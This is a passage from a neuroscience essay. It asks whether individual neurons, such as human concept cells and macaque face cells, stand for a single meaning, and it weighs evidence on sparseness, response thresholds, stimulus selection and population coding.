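| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| Four or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The best single value of *a* is 0.26%, and it fits badly. It predicts twice as many units with one effective picture as there were, and almost none of the 32 units with three or more. A higher *a* would explain those 32 units but would leave too few silent ones. Magyar and Collins then added completely silent neurons to the model. This improved the fit a lot, but the model still predicted too few units with exactly one effective picture.

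In the model that fits the hippocampal data, 6% of units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. The same kind of model also fits the entorhinal cortex, but it does worse in the amygdala and clearly fails in the parahippocampal cortex. Many sorted units contain more than one neuron, so Magyar and Collins repeated the analysis assuming that two thirds of the units were pairs. The less responsive group then grew to 96% of neurons, and the share of pictures they responded to fell to 0.06%. If there are also many undetected silent cells, that share could be as little as a tenth as large.

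The responsive neurons that researchers report are therefore a very unrepresentative sample. A unit in the sparser 94% group has less than a 10% chance of responding to anything in a typical session, whereas most units in the 6% group respond to at least two pictures. Of the 113 units that the model predicts will respond to exactly one picture, about 99 come from the sparser group and 14 from the other. Out of 10,000 things, a unit from the sparser group would respond to about ten on average, and a unit from the other group to about 260. An experimenter who finds a neuron that responds to only one picture cannot tell from that session which group it belongs to.

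An estimate of ten is much closer to a single meaning than 50 to 150, but it is an average. Magyar and Collins point out that their data cannot distinguish between neurons with similar low values of *a*, because nearly all such neurons respond to one picture or none. These neurons might include some true grandmother cells and others that respond to dozens of things. The estimate also grows with the repertoire, as Waydo and colleagues' did.

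A picture can also bring to mind things it doesn't show. A photograph of Aniston may make a patient think of Kudrow, or of a particular evening in front of the television. The neuron might then respond because its one concept is among those the photograph activated. In Magyar and Collins's rough equation, *a* equals the number of concepts active at once times the number of concepts per neuron, divided by the total number of concepts. For a million concepts and an *a* of 0.06%, the number of active concepts times the number per neuron is 600. Each picture would therefore have to activate about 600 concepts if every neuron stood for one, but only ten if every neuron helped represent 60. Magyar and Collins consider even their low *a* much too high for a code with one concept per neuron. However, their equation can't determine the number of meanings per neuron until someone finds a way to count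 the active concepts.

### Thresholds and false alarms

All these estimates depend on a rule for deciding from spike counts whether a neuron responded. In Waydo and colleagues' data, lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three raised the mean *a* from 0.54% to 1.2%. For a repertoire of 10,000 things, that raises the estimate from 54 to 120 things per neuron.

A strict criterion for counting responses can miss reliable ones. If a picture of a spider had made the Aniston neuron fire exactly one spike each time it was shown, the neuron would have fired at 50 times its baseline rate. The researchers would still have recorded no response, because they required at least two spikes.

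A lenient rule causes the opposite problem, counting chance fluctuations as responses. Magyar and Collins note that false alarms must be much rarer than real responses, which is hard to achieve when real responses are so rare. The hippocampal data contain about 116,000 unit-picture pairs (1,194 units × 97 pictures). If chance fluctuations passed the threshold in only 0.1% of those pairs, they would produce about 116 responses, enough to account for nearly all the units with one effective picture. A group of neurons with an *a* of 0.1% would look the same as a group that never responded but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

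Quian Quiroga and colleagues' follow-up tests make it unlikely that all of these responses are false alarms, because chance fluctuations would not produce a response to the same person twice. But the 51 units that passed may have come mostly from the more responsive group, so this evidence doesn't establish the false-alarm rate among the nearly silent units, which are the majority.

The choice between a threshold and a graded measure matters even more. Rolls's formula for *a*, which has no threshold, gave an average of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus. Magyar and Collins argue that a neuron can have such a high value even if it very rarely responds strongly. Suppose one of 1,000 stimuli drives a neuron at 15 spikes a second, and the other 999 produce an average of one spike a second, with a standard deviation of one. With a threshold between the two levels, *a* is 0.001, but Rolls's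 formula gives 0.46 because its result depends almost entirely on the variation in the neuron's weak firing.

Magyar and Collins prefer the threshold because other neurons could easily use a rare, strong response. This is reasonable for a cell whose responses fall into two distinct groups, as those of most human concept cells do. But the threshold assumes that weak firing has no meaning, and so it assumes an answer to the objection. If downstream neurons use small differences in firing rate, the neuron in the example carries a little information about hundreds of stimuli, and its strong response is only the part of that information that is easiest to name.

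### The choice of stimuli

Experimenters don't use a random sample of everything a person knows, which would be the fairest test. They use pictures of celebrities, landmarks, relatives and other things that the patient knows well. Waydo and colleagues suspect that these evoke more responses than less familiar things would, which is another reason they treat their estimate as an upper bound.

The selection can also make *a* too low. The 3% limit from 100 silent trials applies only to the kind of things the experimenter sampled. Magyar and Collins suggest that neurons that hardly ever respond to famous people might respond often to musical tunes, and the other way round. Their two groups of cells may therefore differ only in whether the experimenter happened to test the cells' subject matter. A neuron that responded to none of a hundred celebrities could still respond to a third of melodies.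 Magyar and Collins think the overall proportions would be similar for another class of stimuli, but that would not help anyone label an individual neuron.

Effective stimuli may also lie close together in a space of visual features. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* reports that many of 3,173 neurons recorded in the human amygdala and hippocampus respond to a region of such a space, much as a cell in the visual cortex responds to a region of the visual field. Tests with new pictures confirmed these regions. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a similar space from recordings in the ventral temporal cortex and found that objects from related categories cluster within it. If a neuron responds to one region, a hundred pictures scattered over the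 whole space may include only one from that region, and the neuron will seem to respond to a single object. An experimenter would learn more from a hundred pictures close to the effective one, but could not use them to detect a second, distant region, which is the possibility that matters most for a multiplex response.

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, measured how much their results depended on the stimulus set. They recorded 674 neurons in two macaques, testing each with the same 806 photographs of faces, bodies, animals, plants and artefacts. They then repeated the analysis on thousands of smaller sets drawn at random from the 806. Larger sets gave stronger best responses and higher measured selectivity, because small sets tend to miss a neuron's rare large responses. A small set can therefore make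 a neuron look less selective than it is, even though it also leaves out other stimuli that the neuron responds to.

The choice of pictures can also make the same neurons look more or less selective. Lehky and colleagues measured selectivity by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a neuron has a few extreme responses and many ordinary ones. The average score fell from 3.50 to 2.47 when they added each neuron's responses to 100 more pictures from the most effective quarter, and rose to 3.65 when the 100 came from the least effective quarter.

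Testing these cortical neurons with a limited set of stimuli is a good way to find a strong stimulus, but a poor way to show that no other stimulus works as well. When Lehky and colleagues fitted a curve to the strongest 10% of each neuron's responses, the curve typically implied a maximum not far above the measured responses, so a larger set would be unlikely to reveal much stronger ones. They infer that each neuron responds to a feature simple enough to appear in a limited set. However, a neuron's second-best picture drove it on average 89% as strongly as its best, and the gap narrowed as the set grew. Researchers who name such a neuron after its best picture can therefore expect to find another picture that drives it almost as strongly.

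### Evidence for broader responses in the human brain

The main contrary evidence from the human medial temporal lobe comes from Valdez and colleagues. They worried that repeated viewing might make neurons more selective, so they had patients tell objects apart in a single, more naturalistic session. Across 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, the average fraction of objects encoded was 26%. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, compared with 30% and 19% in the amygdala. Valdez and colleagues conclude that a typical neuron codes for a considerable range of objects from several categories.

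These results differ greatly from Mormann's. Among his hippocampal units, 9% responded to one picture and 5% to more than one, so most responsive units responded to only one. The 26% is also about a hundred times the best single value of *a* that Magyar and Collins fitted to the same region. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. A neuron that responded to 26% of things would respond to none of the 80 other pictures in the Aniston session about once in 30 billion attempts.

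Mormann's patients saw each picture six times and Valdez's patients saw each view of an object six times, so repetition during the recording session is not an obvious explanation either. The response criterion and the task may matter more. Mormann counted only responses that exceeded baseline by five standard deviations, and a method that also counts weak but consistent changes in firing would find many more. Valdez's patients had to tell the objects apart, whereas patients in a screening session usually report only whether a picture contains a person. A neuron may respond to more objects when the patient has to compare them.

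If the different criteria explain the gap, both results could be correct, and a typical neuron would respond strongly to very few things and weakly to many. Applying both criteria to the same recordings would test this. If the different tasks explain the gap, then which stimuli a neuron responds to depends on what the patient is doing, even when the set of stimuli stays the same. Testing this would require recording the same neurons while the patient does both tasks.

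## Face cells and the search for other effective stimuli

Experimenters can't test a neuron with every possible stimulus, but they can choose stimuli likely to show that its label is wrong. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with face cells in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Brain scans can locate the face patches, so experimenters know where to put their electrodes, and a monkey will look at thousands of pictures.

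### Desimone's argument

In 1991, the neuroscientist Robert Desimone, whom Roy quotes, answered the complaint that nobody had tested face cells exhaustively. He granted that there was no absolute proof, but pointed out that several studies had looked for another feature that could explain the responses and had failed to find one. The cells gave virtually no response to textures, gratings, coloured bars and edges, or models of snakes, spiders and food. They responded to real faces and to plastic models and photographs of faces, and many of the cells did so over a more than twelvefold range of sizes.

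Calling a neuron a face cell is an inference to the best explanation: we accept the hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any available rival, though a better one may turn up. This argument is stronger than one based only on the cell's failure to respond to other stimuli, which rules out little when few stimuli are tested, because a rival must also explain the responses that did occur. A preference for curved edges might explain why a cell fires to one photograph of a face, but not why it still fires when the size and lighting of the face change. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* reports that these neurons are also sensitive to whether the features are in the correct spatial arrangement, which a rival would have to explain too.

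The argument depends on which rivals have been tested, though, and experimenters can test only the ones they think of. They would probably never test a visual feature that has no name. Desimone's conclusion would be in doubt if someone found a non-face that drove the cells as strongly as faces do, or a face that failed to drive them because it lacked some particular feature. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the label "face" and gives no reason to think that a cell stands for one individual's face.

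### Larger and harder control sets

Researchers disagree about how strongly a cell must prefer faces to count as a face cell. Afraz and colleagues required a d′ above 1. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.2, and only about half the cells they recorded in face patches reached it. If a cell's responses to faces and to objects follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen face drives the cell more strongly than a randomly chosen object 76% of the time at a d′ of 1, but only 56% of the time at a d′ of 0.2, where chance is 50%.

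Many face cells distinguish faces from other images much better than that, even when tested with a far more varied set than Desimone used. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* describes a test with 700 photographs of scenes containing people, animals, food, sports and other things, most without a prominent face. The researchers recorded 170 units through electrode arrays in the face patches of four macaques. On average, each array responded most strongly to the images with prominent faces. The mean d′ ranged from 1.46 in one monkey to 3.71 in another. On the same assumption, this means that a face evokes a stronger response than a non-face between 85% and more than 99% of the time.

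Everyday scenes contain few things that could be mistaken for a face, so other researchers have chosen pictures that should separate faces from things that resemble them. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports recordings from 371 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw 100 objects in which people see an illusory face, and 100 matching objects of the same kind without one. Some sites responded more to the illusory faces, but the researchers attribute this more to the objects' parts than to their face-like arrangement. That favours the label "object part" over the label "face". The evidence is mixed, however, because *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* mentions earlier recordings in which face-patch neurons hardly distinguished such objects from others.

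Face cells also respond only weakly to some faces. Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, found this with photographs of faces that varied in colour but had the same brightness throughout. A weak response is what we would expect if the cells responded to patterns of light and dark, but someone relying on the label "face" would have predicted a strong one.

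But *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports a result that a pattern of light and dark cannot explain. Researchers recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques while the animals looked at complex natural images. The neurons also responded to parts of an image where a body indicated that a face ought to be, even if something else was there. Earlier studies had generally found that face cells do not respond to bodies, but they usually showed each object by itself. The new result adds an effective stimulus, and it also makes "face" look like a better label than any description of a face's visible features, because those features were missing.

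### Reducing a stimulus to its critical feature

Keiji Tanaka's stimulus reduction method starts with an object that drives a cell strongly. The experimenter simplifies the object step by step, removing colour, texture and parts for as long as the cell keeps responding. The simplest image that still makes the cell respond shows its *critical feature*. If a cell that fires to a cat's head still fires when only a disc with two dark bars is left, it was wrong to label it a "cat" cell.

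Tanaka found cells that responded to star-like shapes, with neighbouring cells responding to stars that differed in the number or size of their points. In a passage that Roy quotes, he concludes that most inferior temporal cells represent features of objects, so a whole object must be represented by a combination of cells. Roy nevertheless counts the star cells as localist. Tanaka made a partial exception for faces, because he thought more information converges on single cells for faces than for other objects.

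A cell's responses to unrelated images can be less puzzling if the images share a critical feature. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These responses look multiplex, but the paper raises the possibility that the images share a feature smaller than any nameable object. If so, many visual neurons seem ambiguous only because researchers describe pictures by the objects in them. Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, extend this kind of explanation to face cells, using selected fragments of natural images to account for how the cells encode faces.

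Stimulus reduction cannot show that a cell has only one critical feature. The experimenter starts from one object and learns which part of it the cell responds to. If the cell also responds to an unrelated object, the experimenter will not discover this without repeating the procedure from that object.

### Faces described by fifty numbers

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) measured how a cell's firing changes as a face changes, rather than looking for the cell's best stimulus. They marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs of faces and used the marked photographs to work out a way of describing any face by 50 numbers. Twenty-five describe its shape, such as the height of the hairline, and 25 describe its appearance once the shape has been standardised. They generated 2,000 realistic faces by choosing the numbers at random, and recorded how 205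 face cells in two macaques responded to three to five presentations of each face. They had selected the cells by testing them with 16 real faces and 80 objects.

Each cell's firing rate turned out to be roughly a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

r = c·f + c₀

Here f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the cell's list of weights and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's *preferred axis*, a direction in the space of possible faces. The cell's firing changes when a face moves along this axis but not when it moves at right angles to it.

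Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes a second to the average face. Its rate rises by six spikes a second for each standard deviation of extra width and by three for each standard deviation of extra hairline height, and no other number affects it. A face two standard deviations above average in width and two below in hairline height produces 20 + 12 − 6 = 26 spikes a second. A face of average width with a hairline two standard deviations above average also produces 26. The two faces can also differ in the other 48 numbers without changing the response.

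Chang and Tsao confirmed this prediction by constructing faces that looked very different but lay at the same point on a cell's axis. The cell responded identically to them. This was true even of cells in the most anterior patch that respond to only a few people, which researchers had taken to encode those individuals. An axis can explain such selectivity, because if only strong firing counts as a response, only faces near one end of the axis will seem effective. No single cell's response was enough to identify a face, but using the responses of all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

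These results support premise 3 for individual faces, because countless faces produce the same firing rate. But premise 2 doesn't hold, since all those faces share a measurable property. The cell's firing has a specific meaning in the same way that a thermometer reading of 20 degrees does, even though many cities can be at that temperature. The experiment doesn't test whether the category label is correct, because all 2,000 stimuli were faces.

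Cao (2025) contrasts this axis-based coding with the exemplar-based coding of concept cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus. Chang and Tsao's findings about the visual cortex therefore do not automatically apply to concept cells.

### Bowers's reply about familiar faces

Chang and Tsao concluded that single face cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers replied that they had not tested the theory they claimed to refute. As in his answer about McClelland's tulip, he stressed that the grandmother-cell theory concerns only familiar things, and the monkeys had never seen these human faces. He argued that we should no more expect a monkey to have a neuron for an unfamiliar human than a human to have one for an unfamiliar monkey. In an interview about the paper, Tsao had asked how a brain could have enough cells for all six billion people on earth. On Bowers's version of the theory, it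 would need cells only for the people it knows.

In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) also think that Chang and Tsao attacked a position nobody held, but for a different reason. They call the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man, because researchers had long proposed that monkeys recognise individuals through the combined activity of many cells. Bowers, however, does take this idea seriously for familiar faces.

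His reply is correct about what the 2017 experiment tested, but it doesn't defend the theory against a similar experiment with familiar faces. She, Benna and colleagues (2024) describe such an experiment in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*. They recorded from three face patches, one each in the inferior temporal cortex, the neighboring perirhinal cortex and the temporal pole. The monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces and 36 familiar ones. Some of the familiar faces belonged to monkeys they saw every day, and they knew the rest from at least a month of daily pictures and videos.

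Familiarity did change how the cells encoded faces. In the first two patches, a cell's preferred axis started out similar for familiar and unfamiliar faces, then diverged, beginning at about 105 milliseconds in the inferior temporal patch. The familiar faces that drove a cell most strongly often lay in the middle of its original axis instead of at the end. But when She and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar faces, an axis still fitted the responses to familiar faces as well as it fitted those to unfamiliar ones.

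This is evidence against Bowers's theory as an account of how most cells in these patches encode familiar faces. It doesn't rule out a small number of dedicated cells. A cell devoted to one familiar monkey would respond to at most one of the 36, and the researchers were measuring axes across the population, not searching for such cells. Bowers could also look for them elsewhere in the brain. But he can no longer say that researchers have tested the axis code only on unfamiliar faces.

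### Images evolved to make a cell fire

The experiments so far used stimuli that someone had chosen or faces generated from a model. *XDream* explains that this is risky because other images might drive a neuron better than any that researchers have found. The XDream method uses the neuron's responses to guide the search. An artificial network turns lists of numbers into images, and a program shows a batch of these images while an electrode records the cell. The program keeps the lists that produced the most effective images, recombines them with small random changes and generates the next batch. Carlos Ponce and others introduced this approach in 2019.

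Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used images evolved for individual neurons to test the label "face cell". They counted a neuron as a face cell if its response above baseline was more than three times as strong for faces as for other objects. The evolved images drove these cells as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired at 26 spikes a second above baseline for human faces, 18 above for monkey faces and 64 above for its evolved images, but 4 below baseline for ordinary objects.

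The researchers then asked people what they saw in 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for other cells. The image generator cannot produce realistic photographs, so the researchers also had it imitate real faces and objects as a control.

| Image | Share of people who saw a face | Average "faceness" rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face | 94% | 4.9 |
| Generator's imitation of a face | 84% | 3.1 |
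| Evolved for a face cell | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for another cell | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photograph of another object | 5% | 1.2 |

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that often occur in faces, and do not represent the category "face". Their images are the kind of counterexample that Desimone's argument lacked. Face cells were already known to respond to clocks and round fruit, but a defender of category cells could dismiss those responses because they were weaker than the responses to faces. A response of 64 spikes a second is too strong to dismiss in that way.

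The neurons belonged to monkeys and the observers were human, so the images may look more like faces to a monkey. Many recordings were also multi-unit, and an image evolved to excite several cells at once might combine features that no single cell requires. Bardon and colleagues' standard is demanding, because any mechanism that recognises faces by their appearance will respond to an artificial image with the right features. Someone who accepts Millikan's account of meaning could compare the evolved image to the pellet that fools a frog, and hold that the cell still means "face". But people didn't mistake these images for faces, and if monkeys see them as people do, strong firing in a face cell is not enough to make the monkey see a face.

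These images also do little to show that face cells are ambiguous in the sense the objection requires. When people had to choose among five categories, they chose "face" for 44% of the images evolved for face cells, compared with 27% of those evolved for other cells and 20% expected by chance. Face cells also generally fired more to natural images that people rated as more face-like. So the evolved images are somewhat related to faces, even though they are not faces. The search may still have missed an unrelated effective stimulus, because the program follows the strongest responses towards one kind of image and can leave others unexplored.

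### Predicting a preference for faces from other objects

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, studied the weaker responses to non-face objects that most studies ignore. They showed macaques hundreds of objects while recording from cells in and around the face patches. The cells gave graded responses to the non-face objects, and the researchers could predict how strongly each cell preferred faces from these responses alone. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain the relationship.

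The result makes sense if face cells have a preferred axis in a space that contains all objects, where things that look alike lie close together. A cell whose axis points towards faces will respond most strongly to them, and more strongly to objects near them in the space than to objects further away. An experimenter can therefore work out the axis's direction without showing any faces. The label "face cell" would then describe only the stimuli at one end of the axis.

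On this account, a clock and a round fruit have intermediate values of the quantity that the cell signals, so its responses to them do not give it extra meanings. Both ends of the scale may matter. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in another visual area, V4, whose axes run from the images that activate them least to those that activate them most. A researcher who listed only the effective stimuli of such a neuron would miss what its low firing rates indicate.

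### Tuning that changes during a single response

If Vinken and colleagues are right, a cell should have the same axis whether the experimenter estimates it from faces or from other objects. Shi and colleagues tested this on 310 visually responsive cells in a middle face patch and 153 in an anterior one, using up to 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. They described each image by 60 numbers from an artificial network trained to classify objects. For each cell, they then calculated one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces.

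When averaged over the whole response, a cell's face axis and object axis were unrelated. Neither axis explained any of the variation in the cell's responses to the other category. The object axes pointed fairly consistently towards the region of faces, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

The researchers divided the response into windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, cells in the middle patch had the same axis for faces and objects, as Vinken and colleagues would expect. The face axis then changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axis stayed the same throughout. In 62% of these cells, the face axis clearly reversed direction along the main dimensions that separate faces from objects. The cells also became sensitive to finer details of a face, such as the distance between the eyes.

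The cells' tuning changed so much that a program trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and vice versa. With enough cells, the late responses were better for identifying individual faces. Shi and colleagues infer that the cells first help to detect a face and then to tell it apart from other faces. They point out that Vinken and colleagues had not examined how tuning changes over time, which would explain why the two studies seemed to disagree.

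The switch does not depend on a strong response. Pictures of animal bodies without a visible face evoked stronger responses than some faces did but did not cause the switch, while some degraded faces caused it despite evoking weak responses. The switch was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces. The cells in a patch therefore respond differently to faces than to other things, but an observer who counts one cell's spikes could easily miss the difference.

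The switch also makes the cell's firing ambiguous in a way that a list of effective stimuli would not reveal. If the cell fires faster at 90 milliseconds, the stimulus probably looks more like a face, but if it fires faster at 130 milliseconds, the stimulus may be either a face with widely spaced eyes or an object further along the original axis. To interpret the firing, an observer needs to know how long ago the picture appeared and whether it triggered the switch. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told The Transmitter, in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning in which a cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli.

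The finding is recent and comes from three monkeys. The axes depend on how a network represents the images, although a second network gave similar results for faces. Many neurons outside the face patches showed a weaker version of the same change, so the change may be common in the inferior temporal cortex.

### How good a label "face" is

None of these searches has shown that a typical face cell responds equally to faces and to something unrelated to faces. The other effective stimuli look somewhat like faces, contain parts that do, or appear where a face should be. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the cells have low perplexity. The strong form of the objection requires unrelated effective stimuli, so it fails for face cells as far as anyone has tested them.

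The evidence supports Desimone's inference less well. A visual feature common in faces, or a direction in object space, now explains the early responses better than the category does. It also explains the responses to clocks and evolved images, and the weak response to faces without differences in brightness. "Face" is still a useful approximation because the things that drive these cells most strongly in natural scenes are usually faces.

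Replacing "face" with the name of one visual feature would not fully solve the problem, because the features that drive a face cell change about a tenth of a second into the response. This is a problem for Roy's view, which requires that an observer be able to interpret a cell by itself. Early in the response, a face cell nearly meets that requirement, since more firing indicates a more face-like stimulus. After the change, the observer has to know whether the stimulus is a face before the cell's firing can indicate anything about the eyes or chin.

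## Whether other neurons and context settle the ambiguity

A face cell's late firing is hard to interpret from that cell alone. But cells elsewhere in the brain receive signals from many neurons at once, and some of those signals differ between faces and other objects, so ambiguity in a single neuron may be harmless. On this reply, premise 3 is true of one neuron, but the problem goes away when the brain combines signals from many.

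### Two neurons and three objects

Suppose neuron 1 fires to a tower or a spider, and neuron 2 fires to a tower or a shoe. Someone who watches both can tell which of the three objects is present, because both fire to the tower, only neuron 1 fires to the spider, and only neuron 2 fires to the shoe.

When a spider and a shoe appear side by side, each drives one of the two neurons, so both fire, just as they do for a tower. The three objects can appear in seven combinations (each alone, three pairs, and all three together), and five of these make both neurons fire. If there were three neurons that each fired to only one object, every combination would produce a different pattern.

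Researchers call this problem the *superposition catastrophe* and trace it to a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. When two patterns of activity occupy the same neurons at once, the blend may not reveal which patterns produced it. (The word has another meaning in research on artificial networks, where Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use "superposition" for the representation of more features than a network has dimensions.)

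Superposition could even create ambiguous neurons. *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* describes earlier models of the visual system that learned by strengthening connections between units that were active together. When two objects appeared at once, these models linked both to the same output units. The paper looks for a solution in spike timing. If the cells for the spider fire at one moment and the cells for the shoe at the next, the two patterns stay separate, but an observer then has to know which cells fired together.

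Ambiguity is less of a problem in a large population than an example with two neurons suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, each object drives a random 1% of them, and ten objects are present. About 96 neurons will fire. The probability that these include all ten neurons driven by a given absent object is about one in 16 billion. An observer who knew every object's pattern could therefore list the ten objects, even though each neuron responds to 1% of all objects. If each object drove half the neurons instead, about 999 of the 1,000 would fire, and a given absent object would look present 61% of the time.

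Reading many neurons therefore works much better for sparse codes, such as those in the human medial temporal lobe, than for dense ones. But the calculation assumes that the patterns are unrelated and that the observer already knows them. Bowers has long objected that people can hold two unfamiliar things in mind at once, such as the made-up words "blip" and "blap", even though they have no stored patterns for them.

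### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers and others tested this argument by training artificial networks. They first reported, in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), that a network trained to hold several words at once in the same units developed localist units for letters and words. The more words it had to hold, the more localist units it developed.

In a second set of experiments in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested whether such a network could also cope with new words. Its 30 input units stood for ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants, which can form 1,000 words. The designers gave no labels to the 200 hidden units between input and output. Connections among these hidden units let the network keep earlier words active while later ones arrived. The network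 had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. One version learned a vocabulary of 30 words and another learned 300. Training continued until each version could recall six familiar words about half the time.

Both versions could repeat familiar words, but only the one with the larger vocabulary could also repeat lists of new words, while the other failed almost completely. The failure was not only due to seeing too few examples, because a network that learned the same 30 words one at a time, and never had to hold a list, got 81% of new words right.

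The researchers then presented all 1,000 words singly and recorded every hidden unit, an exhaustive test that nobody can run on a brain. They scored each unit by taking its lowest activity for any word with a given letter and subtracting its highest activity for any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is fully active for every word with the letter and silent for all others. Only the network that had learned lists from the larger vocabulary contained units with clear labels. One was active only for words with a K. Fourteen of the 30 letters had a unit that scored at least 0.5, and five repetitions of the experiment gave similar results.

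Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the number of words that could have produced a given blend. With only 30 words, the network could produce the most likely ones, but this made it turn new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many lists could have produced the same blend, so the network had to develop units that stayed interpretable when several words were active.

This is good evidence that having to hold several things at once can favour units with one meaning. But the units stood for letters, so in Plaut and McClelland's terms the code was still distributed relative to words. Letter units alone also cannot record which letters belong together. "Cat" and "men" contain the same letters in the same positions as "can" and "met", so a network that only registered which letters were present would confuse the two lists. Cer and O'Reilly propose that the brain solves this problem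 with distributed patterns, in which many units jointly represent which features belong to which object.

When the researchers deleted a unit that was active for a particular letter, the network failed on average on 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. But the unit with the highest score, 0.99 for the letter I, was not the one that mattered most, even though every word had been tried in this network. Deleting it caused no failures on words with an I, whereas deleting another I unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on all of them.

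Units are pushed to become selective only in a system that can keep several things active at once. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that standard feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, cannot do this.

### What the reply concedes

A defender who relies on neuron 2 in this way has to accept that neuron 1 is not localist under Thorpe's 1995 definition, which Roy himself quotes. In a local code, an observer can interpret a unit's activity directly, but in a distributed code the observer must also know the state of other units.

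Roy also quotes Jeffrey Elman, who wrote in the same year that an observer typically can't get interpretable information from single units in a distributed representation. Neuron 1 does not look distributed by that standard, because its firing rules out everything except towers and spiders. Roy presents the two statements as versions of one distinction, but they conflict over the neurons in dispute, which narrow the possibilities to a few unrelated things.

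### Controlling pictures with four neurons

Roy's best evidence that a neuron can have meaning without help from other neurons is an experiment by Cerf and others, *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010). The researchers found four neurons in each patient's medial temporal lobe that each responded to a different picture. On each trial, they briefly showed one of the four pictures as the target, then overlaid it with another so that each was 50% visible. The patient tried to bring out the target by thinking about it. Every 100 milliseconds, a computer adjusted the two pictures, generally making a picture clearer if its neuron was firing faster than the other's. The trial ended when one picture was fully visible or time ran out.

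According to *A theory of the brain*, patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%), failed in 202 and ran out of time in 66. They succeeded in 75% of the trials that did not run out of time, where chance would be 50% if each picture served equally often as the target. They often succeeded on the first trial, so they cannot have relied only on slowly learning which thoughts moved the picture.

Roy treats the firing of the Jennifer Aniston neuron as equivalent to the patient saying that she is thinking about Aniston. He adds that the other three neurons could have responded to a building or a snake without changing what the Aniston neuron meant. He is right that those neurons did not supply its label. But the computer usually compared the firing rates of two neurons before changing the picture, so it was not relying on either one alone.

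A more serious problem is that the computer had to choose between only two pictures, and the experimenters had already matched each to a neuron. Suppose the target is a tower, the other picture shows Bill Clinton, and the tower's neuron also fires to spiders. The patient can then make the tower clearer by thinking of either a tower or a spider, and the computer will record a success in both cases. Choosing between two equally likely pictures takes one bit of information, whereas identifying one of 10,000 familiar things takes 13.3 bits. A stricter test would let the patient think of anything and ask an observer to name it from the neuron's firing.

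Christof Koch, one of the researchers, described the result in terms of groups of neurons rather than single cells. In Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, he says that the instruction to think of Clinton excites a set of neurons that respond to Clinton and suppresses a population that represents George Bush. This description is equally compatible with Roy's view, since many neurons could share one meaning, and with a sparse code in which each of those neurons also responds to other things.

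### Place cells and mixed selectivity

Context could also settle what a neuron's firing means. It can make one effective stimulus more likely than another, as when someone moves to a place with more spiders than towers. It can also change which stimuli drive the neuron, and place cells are the best-known example.

A rat's place cell that fires near the north wall of a square box may fire near the south wall of a round box, or not fire there at all. Neuroscientists call this change *remapping*. Two cells that fired in the same part of the first box may fire in different parts of the second, so the map does not simply rotate. The cells that Leutgeb and Leutgeb described remapped even between very similar environments, which helps to keep memories of similar places distinct.

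Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to combinations of a stimulus and a task, a property called *mixed selectivity*. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and others analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of object, order and type of task. Even after the researchers removed each neuron's overall preference for one aspect of the task, they could decode that aspect from the population's activity. When the monkeys made mistakes, this activity distinguished fewer combinations.

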